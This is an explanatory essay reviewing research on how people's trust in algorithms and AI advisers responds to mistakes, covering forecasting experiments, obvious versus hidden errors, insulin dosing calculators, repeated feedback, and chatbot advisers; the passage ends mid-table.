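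Three online experiments published in 2022 tested whether the explanation applied to AI. Participants judged loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers at an imaginary chemical plant, with advice supposedly from an AI, a conventional computer program or an experienced colleague. They read that their adviser was more than 90% reliable. In the seventh of ten rounds, half of the participants received obviously wrong advice.

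The mistake lowered trust in the X-ray and chemical tasks, but by a similar amount whether the adviser was a machine or a person. Participants trusted the human more throughout. In the X-ray task, average trust was 83 out of 100 for the human and 66 for the AI. In the loan task, people who had seen the mistake estimated their adviser's reliability at 83%, when it had been right 90% of the time. People who had seen no mistake estimated 86%. These estimates did not differ significantly between human and machine advisers, so people overestimated the error rate of both.

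The human in these experiments was an experienced colleague, whereas Dietvorst's participants compared the model with themselves or another participant. This may explain part of the difference, since people have good reason to expect more of a specialist. Either way, not everyone has high expectations of machines for every task.

### Whether a stronger reaction can be rational

Reacting more strongly to a machine's error can be reasonable, because a fixed algorithm repeats its errors. A model that undervalues applicants with unusual careers will do so every time until someone changes it, whereas an admissions officer may notice the problem and adjust. In four of their studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants whether the model or the human was better at learning from mistakes. The average answers ranged from 3.67 to 3.91 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant the two were equal and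 5 meant the human was much better.

Copies of a program also share the same flaws. If 100 hospitals use one program that misses a rare type of fracture, all 100 will miss it. A hundred doctors with the same average error rate will have different blind spots, so a second opinion is more likely to catch the fracture. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. The effect seemed to come from a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. Generalising from one copy of a model to another makes sense, but generalising to unrelated systems is harder to justify.

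A third argument concerns how much people already know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that a new program is wrong in 2% of cases and a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it wrong in 20%. The expected error rate is 3.8%. If the program gets its first case wrong, the chance that it is flawed rises to 53%, and the expected error rate triples to 11.5%.

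The hospital has more experience with doctors. It thinks a newly hired doctor is equally likely to have an error rate of 3% or 5%, so it expects a rate of 4%. If the doctor gets the first case wrong, the expected rate rises only to 4.25%. The same mistake should therefore change the hospital's opinion of the program much more than its opinion of the doctor.

But the hospital should regain trust in the program just as quickly. If the program got its next 20 cases right, its expected error rate would drop to 2.3%, lower than before the mistake. Quick feedback would help, because the hospital would soon learn of those correct results. An early mistake would do lasting damage to that trust only if people stopped using the program or ignored its later successes.

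In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) use "asymmetrical forgiveness" to mean that people react more negatively to an algorithm's errors than to a human's. They say that preferring a human appears to be a serious mistake when the algorithm generally performs better, but may be reasonable when nobody knows which is better. They also suggest that people sometimes forgive human experts out of necessity. For example, a patient whose doctor got a diagnosis wrong will still need a doctor for the next illness.

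These defences don't work well for Dietvorst's participants, because they could see the model's better record. Anyone who saw both forecasters had 15 direct comparisons in the MBA task, or ten in the airline task, and most saw the model do better. Repeated flaws in the model would already have shown up in that record. People also couldn't learn from their mistakes during the paid forecasts, because they got no feedback on them and the airline task had only one paid forecast. Flaws shared by many copies of a model didn't matter when each person was betting on a few forecasts.

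A participant in the MBA task could have doubted the evidence, since 15 students are a small sample and the model's average error was only about 3.5 to 6.5 percentiles smaller than the human forecasters', depending on the study. That doubt is harder to justify in the airline task, where the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. In Study 3b, even people who had seen the model outperform the human forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't seen it perform. The same was true in Studies 1 and 4, but the difference was not significant in the smaller Study 3a.

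### Algorithm appreciation before feedback

Before they see any results, people often prefer algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or other people. Participants made an estimate, read the advice and could then revise their answer. The researchers measured how far they moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

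Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then read advice that the answer was 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Their average score was 0.45 when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The algorithm also had more influence when participants forecast the popularity of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive someone would find a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). On average, the 119 researchers who tried to predict the results of the dating experiment expected the human advice to have more influence.

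Logg and colleagues then used Dietvorst's airline task but showed participants no earlier forecasts. When participants chose between the model and another person, 88% bet on the model, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own forecast. Experiments that make participants choose between a machine and themselves therefore measure self-confidence as well as distrust of machines. This kind of choice resembles an employee's decision about whether to hand a task to AI more than a manager's comparison of AI with other people's work.

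The two papers are consistent, because most people in Dietvorst's Study 1 also preferred the model until they saw it perform. Logg and colleagues point out that people often have to act on forecasts years before anyone can check them. The initial preference for algorithms could then last a long time, and an AI system whose errors were slow to emerge would keep its good reputation, deserved or not.

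### Recovery and convention

Dietvorst's participants made one choice after a short practice session. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, followed 87 people through ten rounds of a flood-protection game. In each round, participants forecast a river's water level, read advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human expert, and could revise their forecast before learning the true level. The advice was very bad in the first round, when following it cost players 30% of their starting money, and good in the other nine.

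Leffrang and colleagues found no sign that people turned against the algorithm more than against the expert right after the bad advice. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight people gave to advice rose about 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert. People hadn't expected more of the algorithm than of the expert at the start, which is another problem for the near-perfection account.

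The experiment was too small to be conclusive. Its estimate of the immediate difference was close to zero, but the margin of error was about 0.27 in either direction, which is large when the average weight on advice was 0.36. The later rise was only marginally significant until the researchers adjusted for people's initial expectations. Still, the rise suggests that quick feedback can restore people's trust in an algorithm when they keep using it. Studies of repeated real decisions, such as insulin dosing, can test this over longer periods.

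People may also judge AI harshly because it is the less usual choice. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 participants in total. In the first, a college tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of the 30. Some participants read that human officers had done the job for ten years, that 85% of the field used them and that the system depended on them. Others read the same about algorithms.

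Participants rated how serious and worrying the errors were on a scale from 1 to 6. When humans were the usual choice, the average rating was 5.01 for the algorithm's errors and 4.23 for the officer's. When algorithms were the usual choice, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31, mostly because people judged the human more harshly. Across the two studies, making the algorithm the usual choice reduced or removed the bias against it, and could even lead people to recommend the algorithm over a human for future use.

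Tariq and colleagues told every participant exactly how many students the officer or algorithm had missed, so their results concern how much an error matters to people, not how often they think errors happen. The findings also suggest that people will judge AI's mistakes somewhat less harshly in jobs where using AI becomes normal, even if those mistakes remain just as quick to spot.

There are signs of such a change. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI than to the human alternative. If the responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to the human alternative would be more favourable than one to AI about 56% of the time. The difference was close to zero in the most recent years, and it shrank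 most clearly in judgments of performance and competence. It was also smaller in more realistic studies.

Other reviews also find that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on the situation. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies that found people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and the task didn't need a personal approach. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, concludes that economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 challenge simple accounts of algorithm aversion. But the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect".

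These reviews mostly measure general attitudes to AI, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues measured what happens after people see it make mistakes. An average near zero could hide a sharp reaction to errors. In Study 1, 65% of people who had seen no forecasts bet on the model, compared with 26% of those who had seen only the model's results. Pooling all four groups would give 44%, which would look like a mild preference for humans and hide that difference.

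## Experiments on obvious and hidden mistakes

Participants in Dietvorst's experiments learned the true answer after every practice forecast, so they didn't have to spot the model's errors themselves. Outside the laboratory, people often do. A reader will notice if a chatbot puts Paris in Germany but may miss a wrong date for a minor treaty. The first is an obvious mistake, one that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. If people lose confidence mainly because of obvious mistakes, AI could look error-prone because its errors are easy to see, even if people judged machines and humans by the same standard.

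In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments on this. In the first, participants avoided an algorithm that made obvious mistakes, but the effect was weaker when the experimenters had boosted the participants' expertise. The second experiment used a predictive model that estimated quantities, and the fourth used a large language model that solved reasoning problems. In both, obvious mistakes put people off more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. Participants also avoided another person who had made an obvious mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm. The third experiment repeated an influential study, possibly the one by Dietvorst and colleagues, and suggested that obvious mistakes partly explained the aversion to algorithms.

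The conference abstract that announced these results reports the direction of the effect but not how much obviousness matters, since it gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. It also doesn't explain why hidden mistakes did less harm. Participants may have missed them if they never learned the right answers. If they did learn the answers, they must have judged the algorithm more harshly for obvious mistakes than for hidden ones they also knew about.

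The similar reaction to humans and algorithms seems to conflict with Tariq and colleagues' finding that people judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than identical human ones. But Tariq's participants rated how serious the errors were, while Müller-Trede's decided whom to rely on. People may be more indignant about an algorithm's mistake and still be just as likely to avoid relying on a person who makes the same one.

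### Equal accuracy, different errors

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, asked people how accurate they thought a machine was. The researchers first had 305 people answer one of three kinds of question: whether a face belonged to someone over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. They then built decision aids that were equally accurate but made different errors. Some erred on questions most people got wrong, some on questions most people got right, and some at random.

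Another 596 people each used one aid for 25 questions and learned after every question whether the aid was right. They then answered 25 more without this feedback. After each set, they estimated the aid's accuracy. The average estimate was about 74% for aids that erred on hard questions and 68% for aids that erred on easy ones. Real accuracy was the same for both kinds of aid and averaged about 75%, assuming groups of equal size.

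Every adviser in this experiment was a machine, and all the groups received feedback on the same schedule, so neither the source of the advice nor the timing of the feedback can explain the six-point gap. The kind of error therefore affects how many errors people think they have seen.

When participants disagreed with an aid, they switched to its answer 43% of the time if it made human-like errors and 26% of the time if it erred on easy questions. But the aids that erred on easy questions changed more answers overall, even though participants underrated them. These aids were right where people tended to be wrong, so participants disagreed with them more often.

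### Paying for a tool that fails at easy tasks

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment at Microsoft Research. The researchers expected a similar result but did not clearly find it. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of the kind used in project planning, and the tool failed on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for half of the groups and on the most complex for the other half.

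Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, for which they would write the instructions themselves. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. After each bid, the computer drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price, not the bid, and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what they think a turn is worth. Someone who thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success should bid 30 cents (0.6 × 50), if they don't mind risk. A lower bid could lose them a turn priced at 20 cents, and a higher one could make them pay 40.

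The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. More errors made people less willing to use the tool, but their bids fell by only 6 cents. Based on the success rates they had seen, the value of a turn fell by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. The comparison is rough because success now also depended on the participants' own instructions.

People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and people who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25 cents. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). The standard error was about a cent, so easy errors could still have lowered bids by 2 or 3 cents more than hard ones, which is about as much as two additional errors lowered them. The experiment had a good chance of detecting only effects of about 5 cents or more.

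Other measures in the same experiment did show an effect. People's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell more after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five on hard diagrams. The bidding result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

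The apparent conflict with Müller-Trede's results may arise because the two teams varied different things. Anthis and colleagues varied how hard the task was, not how hard the errors were to notice. Participants guessed whether each diagram would succeed and then found out, so a failure on a complex diagram was as obvious as one on a simple diagram. They also saw a summary with the percentage of errors before they bid, so they didn't need to estimate it from memory, where a conspicuous error could distort the estimate most.

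Grgić-Hlača's participants had to estimate the accuracy themselves, while Anthis's did not. If this difference explains the different results, telling people the error rate would weaken the influence of obvious mistakes. Nobody has tested this by running the diagram experiment with and without the summary.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

It makes sense to think less of a person who fails at something easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good accountant gets a simple sum wrong 1% of the time and a bad one 20%, while on a hard tax question the good one is wrong 50% of the time and the bad one 80%. If an employer thinks a new accountant is equally likely to be good or bad, seeing one mistake on the simple sum raises the chance that the accountant is bad from 50% to 95%, while seeing one on the tax question raises it only to 62%.

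Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, where it can fail, by assuming that whatever is difficult for people is also difficult for AI. They call this human projection. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

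Another 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance. Their average prediction of 80% was close to its overall score, but they misjudged where it would fail. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, when its accuracy was nearly the same on both.

Participants then saw one of ChatGPT's answers and revised their prediction for a different, hard problem. A failure on an easy problem lowered their predictions by about five percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, compared with about 11 points more when the test-taker was a person. So participants expected ChatGPT to find the same problems difficult as humans do, but penalized it less than a human for failing an easy one. Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded, as a correct answer to a hard problem raised predictions by about 13 points more than a correct answer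 to an easy one.

Projection can therefore make AI look better as well as worse. In another experiment, 117 people chose whether an AI or humans should solve two kinds of problem. Humans got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each. The best choice was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which would get an average of 72% right. After 60 practice rounds with immediate feedback, 34% of the people who had seen the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, gave it both kinds, compared with 15% of those who had seen it presented as a black box. Someone impressed by an AI's success on hard work may underestimate its errors on easy work, even with quick feedback.

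Dreyfuss and Raux also tested reactions to mistakes that no sensible person would make. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Everyone saw three useful answers and then two useless ones. Some participants saw useless answers that were understandable misreadings, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others saw stranger ones, such as a discussion of baby food brands in reply to the same question. A separate group of parents had rated both kinds as equally useless.

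The strange answers lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen strange answers chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (roughly 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (roughly 15) had used the chatbot. Both groups had seen equally unhelpful answers at the same point in the experiment, so the difference came from how strange the mistakes were.

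People probably remember and retell such a mistake because it is so unexpected. A person who made it would seem confused or grossly incompetent, but Dewey made it only because its way of matching questions to stored answers differed from a person's idea of similarity. Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so one absurd reply was weak evidence about the quality of the next hundred. However, participants in these experiments answered questions within minutes, so the results don't show whether absurd mistakes stay in memory longer than ordinary ones.

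### Where AI's errors fall

How misleading an obvious mistake is depends on how AI's errors are distributed. In the Schneier on Security essay that describes checks against human error, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that people's mistakes cluster at the edges of their knowledge, while language models' mistakes are spread more evenly. A model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. It is equally confident in both cases, whereas a person who struggles with calculus will often admit it.

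Recent tests contradict the claim that AI errors don't cluster. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), nearly a third of the questions were answered correctly by all 15 models, and the hardest questions were concentrated in constitutional, administrative and procedural law. The errors are also related to what people find hard. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, compared models with hundreds of thousands of candidates on 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam. The share of candidates who got a problem wrong explained 18% of the variation in the models' average accuracy when the models could reason at length, and 27% when they had to answer almost immediately.

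That leaves most of the variation unexplained. Park and colleagues found that, among models with nearly the same score, one failed mostly on problems that candidates also failed, while another solved the hardest problems and missed easy ones. The type of model matters in other fields too. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) used deliberately confusing computer code and found that the accuracy of small models trained to reason correlated with people's accuracy (0.30 to 0.47), while the accuracy of other models had almost no relationship to it.

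Some models still make mistakes that look absurd. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on questions with a hidden trap. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, a model may recommend walking because it is close, even though the car has to be there. The best model avoided the trap in 54.8% of the 1,145 questions. The researchers selected questions that made a model fail, so the result doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. Failures became more common as a question contained more irrelevant numbers.

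Schneier and Sanders are therefore wrong that AI's errors are evenly distributed, but right that those errors differ from people's. The difference may grow as models improve. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday questions about cause and effect, and found that people and models tended to get the same questions wrong. The leading models were more accurate than the people (87% and 90%, against 71%), but their answers were less like people's. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test using Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong.

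If a model stops making the errors that people also make but still makes the strange ones, its reputation could improve more slowly than its accuracy. For example, if its true error rate falls from 10% to 4% but obvious mistakes remain at 2% of its outputs, a user who notices only the obvious mistakes will see no improvement.

### Obvious mistakes are also found at once

In everyday life, it is hard to separate how obvious a mistake is from when people discover it. They notice an obvious mistake as soon as they read it, but discover a hidden one only later, through an audit, a complaint or an expert. Obviousness and early discovery don't always go together, though, as these examples show.

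| | Discovered at once | Discovered late |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistake | A chatbot advises walking to the car wash | A clerk puts the wrong year in the title of a report that nobody opens for months |
| Hidden mistake | An answer key shows that a plausible forecast was wrong | A bookkeeper enters an invoice under the wrong account |

People who compare a chatbot's obvious mistakes with a colleague's hidden ones are comparing the top left cell of the table with the bottom right. They may think instant feedback makes the chatbot look more error-prone, when some or all of that impression comes from the kind of mistake.

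If a larger share of an AI system's errors are obvious, that alone can make people find its errors sooner than a worker's, so the AI looks worse at first. Suppose the AI errs in 4% of its outputs and half of those errors are obvious, while a worker errs in 6% and a tenth of those errors are obvious. Colleagues find obvious errors the same day and hidden ones within a year, whoever made them. After the first day, the observed error rates are 2% for the AI and 0.6% for the worker, so the AI looks more than three times as error-prone. After a year, all the errors have been found, and the rates are 4% for the AI and 6% for the worker.

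Waiting a year corrects the count in this example, but it may not correct people's impressions. Grgić-Hlača's participants learned about every error in the first 25 questions as it happened, but those whose aid failed on easy questions still thought it was less accurate. Once the hidden errors have surfaced, a manager would therefore do better to use a written tally of obvious and hidden errors than to rely on what staff remember.

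## Insulin dosing: repeated feedback on real decisions

In most of the experiments described so far, participants had little at stake and used the algorithm only briefly. People with type 1 diabetes may decide several times a day, for years, whether to follow an algorithm's advice. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or use a pump. Before a meal, many use a bolus calculator, a program that suggests a dose. They accept the dose or change it, and within hours can see whether their blood glucose is too high, too low or about right.

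*ESCADA* (2021), a paper on safer automatic dosing, gives a simple formula for these calculators:

dose = carbohydrates ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ correction factor

The carbohydrate ratio is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor is how much one unit lowers blood glucose. Both have to be tuned to the patient. Suppose someone with a ratio of 10 and a correction factor of 30 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. Their glucose is 180 mg/dl and their target is 120. The calculator suggests six units for the meal and two to lower their glucose to the target, for a total of eight.

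The formula ignores other things that affect glucose, such as exercise, and relies on the patient's own figures. If the meal really contains 80 grams, the dose is two units too small and glucose ends up about 60 mg/dl above the target. The simplest way to count mistakes is to attribute a bad result to the calculator if the patient accepted its dose, and to the patient if they changed it. This mistake would count as the calculator's, but the patient may well blame their own guess about the meal and so seem forgiving of the calculator.

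Patients see the results equally fast whether they accept the calculator's dose or change it, so neither the calculator nor the patient looks more accurate because mistakes are discovered late. Insulin dosing therefore shows how people react over a long period when they learn promptly about both the calculator's mistakes and their own.

### Whose mistakes change behaviour

Dietvorst and colleagues argued that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm after seeing it err than in themselves after their own errors. Lin, Song-Hee Kim and Jordan Tong tested this on 221,000 insulin dosing decisions in their 2026 working paper, *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, and found the opposite. Patients reduced their use of the algorithm after its mistakes by less than they increased it after their own mistakes. The three had studied the same question in *What Drives Algorithm Use* (2022).

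The abstract of the new paper gives the direction of the difference but not its size. Even a small difference could matter, because patients make so many decisions. Suppose the calculator and the patient each make mistakes at 20% of the meals they handle. Suppose also that each calculator mistake lowers the patient's chance of following it in future by 3 percentage points, each of the patient's own mistakes raises that chance by 6 points, and these effects add up. A patient who starts by following the calculator at 60% of meals will see about six calculator mistakes in 50 meals, which lower use by 18 points, and about four of their own, which raise it by 24.

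Use of the calculator would keep rising until it reached two-thirds. At that level the calculator's mistakes are twice as common as the patient's, but each has half the effect on use. If each calculator mistake instead had twice the effect of a patient's mistake, as the forecasting experiments suggest, use would settle at one-third. The calculator and the patient are equally accurate in this example, so accuracy doesn't justify either preference. Lin's result doesn't show, then, that patients judge error rates correctly, and prompt feedback might even lead them to overrate the calculator.

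Records of real decisions can also mislead. A patient who follows the calculator at 80% of meals will probably follow it after choosing a bad dose themselves, but they would probably follow it after choosing a good one too. A fair test has to compare what patients do after mistakes with what they do after good results from the same source. Circumstances also change between meals. Someone who took too much insulin at lunch may start dinner with low glucose, which may make the calculator's advice easier to accept.

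If the calculator's doses keep turning out too small, patients or their doctors can also change its carbohydrate ratio instead of giving up on it, an option Dietvorst's participants lacked. Anyone who has used the same device for years may also know which of its suggestions to distrust, whereas an office worker trying a new AI tool has neither that experience nor a similar setting to adjust.

### One choice or many

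In a laboratory experiment in the same working paper, the asymmetry favoured humans when people made a one-shot decision, as in Dietvorst's experiments, but favoured the algorithm when they decided repeatedly, as in the insulin data. Lin concludes that feedback on performance is not the fundamental cause of algorithm aversion and may increase the use of algorithms when people interact with them repeatedly.

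In Dietvorst's MBA task, someone who doubted the model had to accept it for all ten paid forecasts or not at all. A patient who doubts the calculator can try it at one meal and ignore it at the next, so giving it another chance is less risky. A patient's own mistake also comes just after they have rejected the calculator's advice, which may make them wish they had followed it. These explanations are guesses, and repeated choice does not always make people bolder. In research on myopic loss aversion, investors who decided more often took fewer risks.

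Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, found a less favourable pattern in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. Players picked a move, saw an algorithm's recommendation, and decided whether to switch. After each round they learned how both options would have done. They often underused the advice, especially after early errors, but relied on it more when its early predictions succeeded.

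Players who had rejected the advice tended to reject it again, whereas those who had accepted it reacted to the result. This conflicts with the insulin data, in which patients returned to the algorithm after making mistakes themselves. Familiarity with algorithms may partly explain the difference, since players who knew more about them relied on the advice more and responded differently to results. Gill and colleagues cite other conflicting evidence, including a 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which one round of poor advice reduced reliance on an algorithm considerably more than reliance on a human expert. People who repeatedly choose whether to use an algorithm therefore won't necessarily forgive its mistakes.

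### Forty rounds of share prices

*Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021) followed 143 German students through 40 decisions. In each round, the students either predicted whether a share price would rise or fall or let an algorithm predict it. The price depended on four published figures and a random element. The algorithm used the figures as well as anyone could, but the random element made it wrong 30% of the time. A correct prediction earned 50 cents.

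The experimenters told the students that the algorithm was right 70% of the time and checked that they had understood. Guessing would be right about half the time. A student could expect to earn €14 by always using the algorithm and €10 by always guessing. Students could also match the algorithm by doing its calculations with a pocket calculator, but only five consistently did so.

| Rounds | Decisions left to the algorithm |
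|---|---|
| 1–5 | 25% |
| 6–10 | 42% |
| 11–15 | 46% |
| 16–20 | 49% |
| 21–40 | 51% |

The students knew the algorithm's error rate before they started, so a lack of information about it can't explain their early reluctance. Filiz and colleagues argue that the students overestimated themselves and that feedback corrected this. After every round, students saw how the price had moved, how much they had earned, and how much they would have earned by always using the algorithm.

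Chance makes this lesson slow to learn. Someone who guesses in every round has a 36% chance of doing at least as well as the algorithm over the first five rounds, about 12% over 20 rounds, and about 4% over 40. A student who ignored the algorithm and did no worse for five rounds had learned very little about who was better, but may have felt they had learned more.

Students also stopped learning early, and in the second half of the experiment they still turned the algorithm down in almost half of their decisions. If they had guessed in all the decisions they kept for themselves, they would have earned an average of about €11.80 instead of the €14 they could expect from the algorithm. No group played without feedback, so some of the increase may have come from practice or from students growing tired of making predictions.

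Few workplaces show people a running comparison like that. An employee who rewrites an AI system's draft rarely finds out how well the original would have done. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which people learned how accurate an algorithm was and could assess their own skill through training and summary feedback. Comparing the two directly encouraged people to use the algorithm selectively, which is sensible when a person is better at some of the cases. People can't do this if they know only the algorithm's error rate.

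### One bad result in a good run

Feedback can increase trust over a series of decisions even if individual bad results reduce it, as in the two experiments reported in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. The 1,511 participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then went through the same couples again with an AI's prediction and could revise their estimates. Half of the experimental groups also learned the actual outcome after each couple. Some groups saw explanations of how the AI made its predictions.

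The researchers measured trust by the weight people gave to the AI's advice, using the same formula as Logg and colleagues. Feedback reliably increased this weight, while explanations did not. But after following advice that turned out worse than their own first estimate, people often moved away from the AI's advice on later couples. For example, someone whose first estimate was 40% might see the AI predict 60% and answer 35%, a weight of −0.25. Others overshot the AI's prediction, answering 70%, a weight of 1.5. Because of both reactions, people's predictions improved much less than their trust did.

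A hypothetical run of ten pairs shows how trust can rise overall despite sharp falls. A participant starts by giving the AI's advice a weight of 0.30. The weight rises by 0.05 each time the advice turns out better than the participant's own estimate and falls by 0.10 each time it turns out worse. The AI's true rate of bad advice is 20%.

| Couple | AI's advice | Weight on advice afterwards | Share of bad advice so far |
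|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better | 0.35 | 0% |
| 2 | Better | 0.40 | 0% |
| 3 | Worse | 0.30 | 33% |
| 4 | Better | 0.35 | 25% |
| 5 | Better | 0.40 | 20% |
| 6 | Better | 0.45 | 17% |
| 7 | Better | 0.50 | 14% |
| 8 | Worse | 0.40 | 25% |
| 9 | Better | 0.45 | 22% |
| 10 | Better | 0.50 | 20% |

Someone who never learned the outcomes would have no reason to change their trust from 0.30. The participant with feedback reaches 0.50, although a researcher who looked only at the third and eighth couples would see trust fall sharply. Under this rule, trust rises in the long run as long as less than a third of the advice is bad. The last column shows the error rate the participant could infer for the AI at each point, which swings from 0% to 33% before settling at the true rate. Prompt feedback therefore leads the participant to underestimate the error rate, then overestimate it, before getting it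 right.

Counting good and bad results doesn't measure how bad the bad ones were. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 people. In the first, experienced participants favoured the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. A patient with this habit would favour an insulin calculator that did slightly better than they did at 19 meals out of 20 but caused a dangerous low at the other. Frequent feedback could therefore make an algorithm look safer than it is.

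### Users who quit and mistakes that surface late

The participant in the invented run kept seeing the AI's advice whatever happened. Outside an experiment, people can stop using a tool after a bad result and miss the good results that would have followed. Suppose many people try an AI tool that is wrong 20% of the time, and each quits at the first error. Someone who quits after one answer has seen an error rate of 100%, and someone who quits after five has seen 20%. The average observed rate across all these people is 40%, twice the true rate, even though everyone counted correctly.

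This distortion depends on prompt feedback. If the same people learned the results only after every ten answers, each would see ten results before they could quit, and the average would be 20%. The distortion also depends on people being free to quit, which the speed-dating participants were not. Instant feedback can therefore make AI look more error-prone than it is when people give up on it quickly, but it tends to correct their estimates if they keep using it.

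The 221,000 insulin decisions probably include few from people who stopped using the calculator. Patients who kept using it may have been unusually forgiving, or their calculators may have been unusually good. Either would make the reaction to the algorithm's mistakes look milder than it is among everyone who has tried one.

The insulin study also compares an algorithm's mistakes with a person's own, whereas an employer compares them with somebody else's and may learn about the two at different times. In a hypothetical case, a worker splits about 90 tasks a month with an AI tool. The error rates and the worker's reactions to mistakes are the same as in the earlier patient example. The tool's mistakes show at once, but the worker's own take a month to surface. During that month only the tool's mistakes affect the worker's choices, and use of the tool falls from 60% of tasks to about 35%.

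When the worker's own mistakes start to be discovered, use of the tool recovers and eventually settles at two-thirds, the same level as if all the mistakes had been visible immediately. This assumes the worker still connects each mistake discovered late with the decision not to use the tool. If half of the worker's mistakes were never discovered, use would settle at 50% instead, and if three-quarters were never discovered, it would settle at one-third.

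## Chatbot advisers that are often wrong

A chatbot that answers instantly can look less error-prone than it is, because mistakes don't harm its reputation while they go unnoticed. A patient who takes too much insulin usually finds out within hours, but other mistakes take much longer to discover. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they need permission to build a garden wall gets an answer in seconds, but may learn that it was wrong only when the council writes to them a year later. If nobody complains about the wall, they won't learn at all.

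*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments on how people treat a chatbot when they do or don't find out that it was wrong. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. Every question had two possible answers. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone takes a rock out of a canoe and puts it in the pool. (It goes down, but only 19% of students got this right in a trial run.)

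Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

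| Experiment | Participants | Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Switched if the adviser had always been right | Switched if it had been right half the time | Switched if it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | One they were sure about | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
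| 3 | 97 | One they were sure about | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

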